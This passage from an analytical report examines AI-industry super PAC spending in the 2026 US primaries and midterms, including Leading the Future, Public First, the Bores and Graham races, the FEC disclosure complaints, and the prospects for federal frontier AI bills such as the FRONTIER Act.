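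These totals leave out spending on state races, which groups do not report to the FEC. In August the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First had run ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. The ads cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

### Anthropic's second gift

On 21 July Anthropic announced another $20 million for Public First Action, bringing its total to $40 million. It said that neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local elections. In Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a company spokesperson also confirmed the restriction on the first gift, but mentioned only federal elections. If Anthropic described its terms accurately in July, neither gift could lawfully have paid for campaign advertising in a race like the one in Florida.

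Transformer suggested that candidates who favoured AI safety rules might be outspent by more than people had expected, because they could not count on Anthropic's money. Public First Action's network had planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections, but by late October its super PACs had spent less than $25 million on federal races. Anthropic's restriction alone doesn't explain the shortfall, because Public First Action had raised over $60 million from other donors by the end of June. Some of those donors may have set conditions of their own, and tax law limits how much of a nonprofit's work can be electoral.

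### What the 5% figure measures

Sledge found in late October that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. He also found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Sledge used independent ratings to decide which races were contested. The ratings came from the analytics site FiftyPlusOne, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarises his findings. Such ratings sort seats by how likely each party is to win them, so an advertisement for a Republican in a district that Republicans win by 30 points counts as general election spending but not as contested spending.

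Sledge's 5% figure is the share of the networks' total spending, including the primaries, that went to contested races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and Public First $1.1 million. Primary spending brought the total to $59.2 million, and 5% of that is about $3 million. So roughly 35% of the networks' general election money went to contested races. If all of it had, Sledge's figure would still have been only 14%.

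The networks did cut their spending sharply after the primaries, though. Excluding the money spent on Bores, they had put $29.4 million into primaries, more than three times what they had spent on the general election as of eight days before the vote.

Leading the Future had spent about $2.3 million of its general election money on contested races, all of it to help Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Her state normally elects Republicans comfortably, so the network may have thought she was safe when it started spending, and the race may have tightened later.

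### Whether New York made the networks cautious

Sledge suggested that the Manhattan primary may have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". The strongest evidence is that Leading the Future never chose another target, although the Fairshake method it was copying works better if a group carries out its threat more than once. The network did not lack money, as it reported $34 million in cash in its last filing before Sledge's article. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

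Leading the Future had attacked no one except Bores before the primary, so its lack of attacks in the autumn was consistent with how it had behaved in its other races.

The public had also turned against data centres during those months. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised them. A network worried about that hostility would have kept a low profile even if Bores had never run. Sledge similarly wrote in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the history of these super PACs had followed the change in public opinion.

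In the same discussion he suggested a motive other than caution, which is that the networks may have supported candidates in safe seats "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. This fits what Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in July, that the network was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A donor who wants grateful members of Congress has little reason to gamble on close races. But this motive does not explain why the network finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, unless it was saving the money for 2028.

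General elections are also a poor place to spend a few million dollars. The Intercept reported that advertising in House and Senate races passed $4 billion; $8.5 million was about 0.2% of that. Campaigning also tends to persuade fewer people in general elections than in primaries. A network could therefore reasonably spend most of its money in the primaries, whatever happened in New York. Fairshake, however, took part in a crypto campaign of more than $64 million over Ohio's Senate seat.

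Public First's spending fits the idea of a frightened industry least well. The network spent less after the New York primary, but a larger share went to attacks. It had spent only $98,000 against candidates by 9 July, then attacked Franzese in Florida and spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado.

Neither network has confirmed any of these explanations. The primary probably helps explain why Leading the Future stopped trying to make an example of a candidate, because its one attempt had brought the target fame and $19 million in support. It explains less well why the networks spent little on contested general election races, which they had other reasons to avoid.

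### Summit Ridge and Lantern

Leading the Future's affiliates disclosed which candidates they spent money on, but very little about whom they paid. By the time of Sledge's article, Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, a new Delaware company, and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to another new Delaware company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Together these payments total $38.7 million, more than the $35 million in independent expenditures that the two committees had reported by early December, so they must also have covered other costs or included some money in advance.

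A super PAC normally hires several firms for a campaign. If it pays a pollster $50,000, a film crew $100,000 and an agency $850,000 to buy airtime, its FEC report lists all three payments, and anyone can look up who else those firms work for. If it instead pays $1 million to one company that hires the same three firms, the report lists only that company.

The watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint about this on 5 May. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* calls the two firms shell companies set up to hide how the super PACs spent their money. The group alleged that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending to the firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both companies were registered on the same day in 2025 and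 gave mail centres as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) names Vlasto as a respondent because he was Think Big's treasurer.

Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Center, told Sledge that some of the firms doing the work might not want their names in FEC reports. For example, a consultant who also works for Democratic candidates might lose clients by helping to attack a Democrat. The missing names make the ban on coordination harder to enforce, because outsiders cannot check whether a super PAC and a campaign shared a consultant. The Center's complaint concerned disclosure, and nothing in the record shows that Think Big coordinated with any campaign in Manhattan.

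Leading the Future told WIRED that its methods were legal, but did not respond to Sledge. The FEC has not settled whether the methods were legal, and in late October it had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Projections the next morning gave them 255 House seats, up from 214, and 55 Senate seats (Redman 2026, *Your Comprehensive Guide to Yesterday’s Election Results*). The result was bad for any group that had mostly backed Republicans, as Leading the Future had since the summer.

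Wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI policy also did badly. According to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026), Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

The most widely quoted tally of the tech industry's results comes from Molly White, who runs Citation Needed. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. By her count, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

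Most of that was crypto money. AI groups had spent $79 million of the $250 million in her headline, and crypto groups about $170 million. In the twelve competitive races the imbalance was greater still, because crypto groups had spent over $64 million in Ohio alone. The AI spending that White lists for those races comes to about $10 million:

| AI group | Race | Spending | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
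| Leading the Future | South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Public First | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |
| Public First | Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
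| You Can Push Back | Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Won |
| Guardrails Alliance | North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas | About $2.1 million for four Republicans | Lost all four |

"Won" means that the group's side won. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, belongs to neither network.

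Leading the Future lost both of its races on this list. Public First won two out of three, but spent slightly more on the one it lost. These are too few races to show that either network was better at choosing candidates or at advertising. Much of the money also went on primaries. Buckhout and Marques both became their party's nominees, which was what the networks had paid for in the spring, but lost to Democrats in the autumn.

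### "Data Center Darline"

Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina. Lindsey Graham's sister took over his Senate seat in July after his death, and American Mission and a new affiliate, Building the Future, spent heavily to help her keep it. Building the Future, which supported candidates who favoured data centres, began advertising only in mid-October. Published totals for the spending on her race range from White's $4.1 million to $5.2 million in Citation Needed's later count. The higher figure would be 14% of everything the network spent.

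Graham had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). That comparison covers only spending in support of candidates, so it excludes the larger sum that Think Big spent against Bores. In an August debate Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website under that name. A group supporting Andrews ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October showed the two candidates tied at 48%, and Andrews won the election.

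Bores's rivals had likewise turned the AI money spent on his behalf into an argument against him.

The argument's effect in South Carolina is hard to judge. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas, another strongly Republican state, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Graham had been a senator for less than four months and was running in a very bad year for her party. She might have lost even if AI donors had not helped her, and their money may even have narrowed her loss.

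Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then as AI "boosters", based on their votes and public statements. Those losses may not reflect voters' views on AI, because Republicans in Congress leaned towards the booster end of Newsweek's scale on data centres, averaging 3.64 out of 5. If most Republicans in close districts were boosters, most of those who lost would have been boosters even if no voter had thought about AI. A fairer test would compare boosters with sceptics from the same party in similar districts.

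### Why a high win rate can mislead

A group that wants to look powerful can support candidates who are certain to win. Suppose a super PAC spends $100,000 on each of 45 strong favourites and $2 million on each of five candidates in close races. All 45 favourites win, along with one of the other five.

1. The group has backed 46 winners in 50 races, a win rate of 92%.
2. It has spent $14.5 million, of which $8 million, or 55%, went to losers.
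3. In the close races, where its money might have changed the result, it won one out of five.
4. If it had also given $10,000 to each of another 50 certain winners, its win rate would have been 96%, for an extra $500,000.

The 92% is slightly lower than the group should have expected. If each favourite had a 98% chance of winning and each candidate it backed in a close race had a 50% chance, it would have backed 46.6 winners on average without spending anything.

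Fairshake's results followed this pattern. A spokesperson said the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its spending had gone to candidates who lost.

In *Election results*, a page of her tracker, White classes a general election as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning towards one party. She treats races rated "likely" or "solid" for one party separately. Applied to the AI networks, this split misses seats that are safe in November but fiercely contested in the primary, as Manhattan's 12th district was. White scores primary money separately for this reason, and a fair record of either network needs both scores.

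### How the networks described their own results

Leading the Future spent money in 50 races. It put $13.4 million, or 36% of the total, into two of them, Bores's and Graham's, and an average of about $500,000 into each of the other 48. If it had lost only Graham's race, it could have advertised 49 wins in 50 races, including Bores's defeat.

Hunt's "deep bench" claim has the same problem. The network can fairly say that members of Congress it supported won their elections. It had spent $1.1 million on advertising for one of them, Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from the Bronx. But forecasters rated his seat solidly Democratic, so the money could have made a difference only in his primary. According to Stan, who cites WIRED, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That spending did not put the winners in Congress, though it may have earned the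 network some goodwill with them.

In October, Public First's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Sledge, "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." Leading the Future spent roughly another $2.6 million on the general election after 26 October, so he was wrong that it was going dark. His claim about its backers has more support. Leading the Future's super PACs had raised $75.8 million by early July and only about $5 million more by early December. Donors may have lost interest, or seen no need to give to a group that still had tens of millions of dollars.

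After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Graham's defeat was an expensive failure for Leading the Future. But most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan, and Public First's candidate in Alabama was among those who lost in November. Public First's best result was in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 opposing Evans, a Republican, in a year when Democrats gained about 40 House seats. The money may have helped to defeat him, but candidates like him tend to lose in such years anyway.

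## November 2026 and after: what the loss meant for AI regulation

Before the primary, several observers expected the result to influence politicians elsewhere. The pollster Adam Carlson told NOTUS that a win for Bores would "embolden a lot of people", particularly Democrats, to take a tougher line on AI. Michigan Public reported that Molly White expected the winning side to use its victory "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". If they were right, Bores's defeat should have discouraged legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

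Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he was not "convinced that AI is a top priority for voters". But Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told The Information that AI had become "a litmus test for other candidates". Lasher had used the AI money as an argument against Bores, which gave other candidates a reason to refuse it.

### Whether legislators backed away from AI bills

Members of Congress kept introducing bills to regulate AI after Bores lost. On 23 July, a month after the primary, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the risks of the most capable models (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill's full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", which is close to what Bores had wanted Congress to add to the RAISE Act.

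The bill is stricter than New York's final law in one important way. It would let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully breaking one would be a crime. Hochul had removed the ban on releasing dangerous models from the RAISE Act, so on this point the federal bill is closer to the earlier version that Leading the Future had attacked.

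They had started work before Bores lost, however. Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, by 4 June (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covered safety disclosures, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside verification, and it came after Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Think Big had been advertising against Bores for six months by then. The July bill therefore shows that its sponsors carried on after the primary, but not that the primary encouraged them.

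Others became bolder in the autumn. In September, Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, broke with Trump and asked congressional leaders to quickly hold hearings with AI executives (Deseret News' *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026)). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers in general more willing to regulate AI, though unlikely to do so soon. For their 2027 session, Utah legislators were planning limits on the use of AI in election campaigns (Rikard-Bell's *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (2026)).

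This is good evidence against a general retreat, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. A legislator who quietly drops an idea for a bill leaves no record, and few would admit they were frightened. The pressure could also have weakened bills without reducing their number. The federal proposals included preemption, which Leading the Future wanted, but the June draft already had it before Bores lost.

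Politicians weighing the risk also had a new example in Sherrod Brown. Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat him in 2024, and he returned to the Senate in November by beating Jon Husted in Ohio.

### How other sponsors of AI laws fared

Four other politicians who had put their names to AI safety or regulation bills won their 2026 races.

| Politician | AI bill | AI-funded support | AI-funded opposition | Result |
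|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | RAISE Act, New York | $19 million | $8 million | Lost primary |
| Micah Lasher (D) | RAISE Act, as co-sponsor | None known | None from Leading the Future | Won primary and seat |
| Scott Wiener (D) | SB 1047 and SB 53, California | Over $3 million reported | None from Leading the Future | Won House seat |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado AI bill | About $1 million in the primary; $600,000 against his November opponent | None from Leading the Future | Won primary and House seat |
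| Doug Fiefia (R) | HB 286, Utah | None known | None known, but the White House opposed his bill | Won primary and State Senate seat |

Wiener, a California state senator, had the best-known record on AI after Bores's. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's first AI safety bill in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. In November Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, defeating Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

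His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Newly Elected California Congressman Scott Wiener Vows Push* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. That wording must be imprecise, because a nonprofit of this kind may not give money to a congressional candidate. Public First's super PACs presumably spent the money on his behalf. Most of it must have been spent before the summer, since they had spent only about $1.1 million on all general election races by late October.

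Wiener's opponents criticised Public First's support for him because Anthropic had donated to the nonprofit. He replied that Public First supported him because no other American lawmaker had written an AI law and got it passed before he did. Lasher had made a similar charge against Bores, but Wiener won despite it. He has since called for limits on the computing power that companies use to develop AI, which would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

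Rutinel's Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th district came a week after Bores's. He led Shannon Bird, a former state representative, by 60.6% to 34.6% when the Associated Press called the race (Downs 2026, *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary for Colorado House seat*). That 26-point lead is too large to credit to the roughly $1 million that Chris Larsen's super PAC had spent to help him. In November, Rutinel unseated the Republican congressman Gabe Evans as Democrats gained seats across the country (Scripps News 2026, *Democrat Manny Rutinel flips competitive Colorado 8th District*).

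Fiefia is the most interesting comparison, because the pressure on him came from his own party's president. His AI Transparency Act would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and face lawsuits from whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 12 February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

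On 23 June, the day Bores lost, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Fiefia had criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during the campaign, Axios reported, and he promised to keep working on AI in the Senate. But voters may simply have wanted to remove incumbents, since Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, and another prominent Republican lost their primaries the same night (KSL's *Stuart Adams, Trevor Lee, Dan McCay lose reelection bids in Utah Legislature*).

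The two biggest AI networks spent $1.3 million on congressional primaries in Utah, according to Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026). Fiefia, however, was running for a state office.

These results suggest that sponsoring an AI bill is not a liability with voters. They give other legislators much less evidence about the danger of being attacked for it, because Leading the Future did not spend against any of the four winners. The White House's letter took the least effort of any successful pressure in this group, and it helped to stop a bill without anyone losing an election.

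State legislators also organised against preemption while the campaign against Bores was at its height. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state AI laws. Fiefia, one of the signers, leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, the Vermont Democrat who had said that legislators like her were nervous about what was happening to Bores.

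### Opinion and salience

National surveys found broad support for the kind of law Bores had written. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which is consistent with NBC's March poll.

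These are measures of opinion. AI's salience, or how much it matters to people when they vote, was much lower, as its 29th place in the Blue Rose survey showed. An issue also can't change a result unless the candidates differ on it.

Suppose 900 of a district's 1,000 voters want AI safety rules.

1. If both candidates promise the rules, the issue moves nobody, however strongly people feel.
2. If only one candidate promises them but everyone votes on other subjects, it still moves nobody.
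3. If only one promises them and 50 people vote on AI alone, those 50 might split 45 to 5. Had they otherwise split evenly, the issue would improve that candidate's margin by 40 votes, or four percentage points.

Bores's loss is weak evidence of how a supporter of AI rules would do against an opponent of them, because Bores and Lasher had both sponsored the RAISE Act. A voter who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have chosen either. The Manhattan primary was therefore a poor test of voters' feelings about AI, although NOTUS had called it one of the purest.

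Many voters also had little reason to choose between the parties on AI. In an April poll by The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos, 51% of Americans trusted neither Republicans nor Democrats to handle it well, NOTUS reported.

After the midterms, accounts still differed on how important AI had been. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that it had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI had rarely been the headline issue. Part of the disagreement depends on whether electricity bills count as an AI issue, because much of the autumn campaigning on AI was about data centres.

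### Data centres in the November elections

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. According to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised to halt construction of new data centres. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) noted that Republicans had held all three offices for years and that all three states are major sites of data-centre building.

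Campaigners talked about AI mainly in terms of household costs and favours for big companies. Brown told Ohio voters that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", with data-centre builders getting tax breaks while voters paid more for power. Republicans were late to recognise the political risk. Husted sponsored a bill to stop consumers from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it did not pass.

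Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, about five times what AI-funded groups had spent on Bores. Political professionals don't usually spend that much on a message unless private polling supports it.

Public polling is consistent with this. About three-quarters of voters in NBC's exit poll opposed a data centre in their own community, Mansoor reported. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their choice for Congress, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. That figure is hard to compare with Blue Rose's ranking of 39 issues, because a voter can call many issues "key" without ranking them, and because Blue Rose's category was AI in general rather than data centres.

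The clearest votes were local, because people voted directly on data centres. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counts 47 measures to restrict them, in ten states, and reports that 77% of nearly 266,000 votes favoured restrictions. Its totals for how many measures passed are inconsistent, but nearly all did. The average measure drew only about 5,700 votes, and residents are most likely to put such a question on the ballot where they already object to a project. The results show how strong local opposition can be, but they do not represent the whole country.

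It is harder to say how many congressional seats the issue decided. Democrats won nearly every competitive race, including some where Trump's unpopularity alone would have brought them gains. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign of the issue's power. In Utah, though, Representative Blake Moore won a June primary against a challenger who had made an issue of Moore's position on a huge proposed data centre. Moore had declined to oppose it, asking instead for local people to have a say over water and other resources.

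The prediction that AI would not decide votes has therefore held up for AI safety but looks weaker for data centres. Bores had built his reputation on safety, while Lasher supported a moratorium on data centres. A voter angry about a power bill may have no opinion on safety rules, such as whether a developer should report a stolen model within 72 hours.

Politicians have already begun to treat support for data centre limits and support for AI regulation as one mandate. Congresswoman Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) argued that the midterms showed support for AI guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Polls support her claim about what people want, but the election results are better evidence for limits on data centres than for the kind of law she was sponsoring.

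### Whether candidates refused AI money

Candidates cannot refuse an independent expenditure the way they can refuse a donation to their own campaigns. They can only condemn the spending and hope voters believe them. Lasher had condemned both AI networks, but neither was supporting him.

The strongest claim for refusing technology companies' money came from two campaigners at the advocacy group Make the Road Action, who wrote in the magazine In These Times that refusing it had helped candidates win. They named Will Lawrence, who took a Michigan House seat from the Republican Tom Barrett. But most of their evidence concerns politicians who accepted such money and lost. They found that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives.

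This has the same weakness as Newsweek's count of defeated AI boosters, because it doesn't show how often similar incumbents lost without Palantir's money. A better example in the article is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat the campaigners considered friendly to the industry, who lost to a progressive. The national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, though the campaigners don't say whether the winner had refused AI money.

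Wiener and Rutinel did well with support from AI-funded groups, and Wiener defended the support he received. Darline Graham also had a great deal of such support and lost. The groups backing Wiener wanted more regulation, while those backing Graham wanted more data centres. This suggests that voters may care about what donors want as well as where the money comes from.

Another approach was to make the gifts smaller. In June, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was trying to direct modest sums from technology donors to other Democrats, reasoning that voters would mind less if the contributions weren't "billionaire-size", in The Information's phrase. On this evidence, some Democrats were trying to make AI money less embarrassing, but there was no broad movement to give it up.

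### Federal law in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The main argument about the FRONTIER Act is over what would happen to state laws like New York's. Its sponsors have moved towards the states:

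- In June, the Great American AI Act draft would have frozen many state AI laws for three years.
- In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed this to state duties on frontier developers, such as risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. States could keep rules that protect children.
- On 19 November, Trahan published a summary under which state laws that gave more protection would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast.

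The November change matters a great deal for the RAISE Act. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a floor rather than a ceiling. The July version might have overridden most of the RAISE Act, which deals mainly with disclosures and incident reports. But the official July summary refers to "new" state obligations, so existing laws might have been unaffected.

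The Democrats' victory is the most likely reason for the softer position in November, since it gave Trahan's party control of both chambers starting in January. The Manhattan primary may have contributed by making more people aware of preemption, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

Incoming members of the new Democratic majority in Congress were drafting AI bills within days of the election, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Wiener called on 3 December for such action within the first 100 days. He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, until strong safeguards exist. He also wants a federal regulator and a cap on computing power for AI research and training.

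These proposals go well beyond the RAISE Act, partly because of events since the primary. Wiener cited a November report by the evaluator METR that many people read as evidence that Anthropic's models were already contributing to their own improvement. He had hoped Congress would act before the end of the year. Sanders has gone further, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

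Trump can veto any of this. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from his administration, which favours a hands-off policy. On 6 November, with some ballots still uncounted, Aronoff put the Democrats at 259 House seats and 54 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need:

- 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, so at least six Republicans
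- 67 senators to override a veto, so at least 13 Republicans
- 290 representatives to override it in the House, so at least 31 Republicans

A law therefore needs either Trump's agreement or many Republicans to break with him. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described this as a chance to pass light rules that both sides could accept. The FRONTIER Act has Republican sponsors and is a more plausible basis for such a deal than Wiener's plan. The act's opponents could still ask for the stronger preemption in exchange for their votes.

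AI companies will also be able to influence the outcome without winning elections. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to figures reported by Michigan Public. That was nearly twice what AI-funded groups later spent on Bores. Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $1.02 million.

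### What one seat could have changed

The November results strengthened White's argument that one junior member would have little effect on AI legislation. With 259 seats, House Democrats could lose 41 of their own votes and still have a majority of the full chamber, so they were unlikely to need the vote of the member for New York's 12th district. Lasher would probably vote as Bores would have on most AI bills, and those bills would have faced the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House with either man in the House.

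But members also write bills, question executives and persuade colleagues. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told Michigan Public that this kind of spending "really helps shape who is at the table". Bores had negotiated a frontier AI law line by line, so he might have noticed if a federal bill required companies to report a stolen model only after someone had been hurt, as New York's final law generally does.

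Wiener's first month as a member-elect shows how much attention a newcomer with that background can attract. He has said he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. But he was going to be in Congress whether or not Bores won, so Bores would have been the second expert there supporting AI regulation. Within a month of Bores's defeat, six members had introduced a bill resembling his main proposal.

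Lasher won the seat in November and appears to have said little publicly about AI since. AI was also a low priority in his campaign. Bores's Assembly term ends on 31 December 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect the next day.
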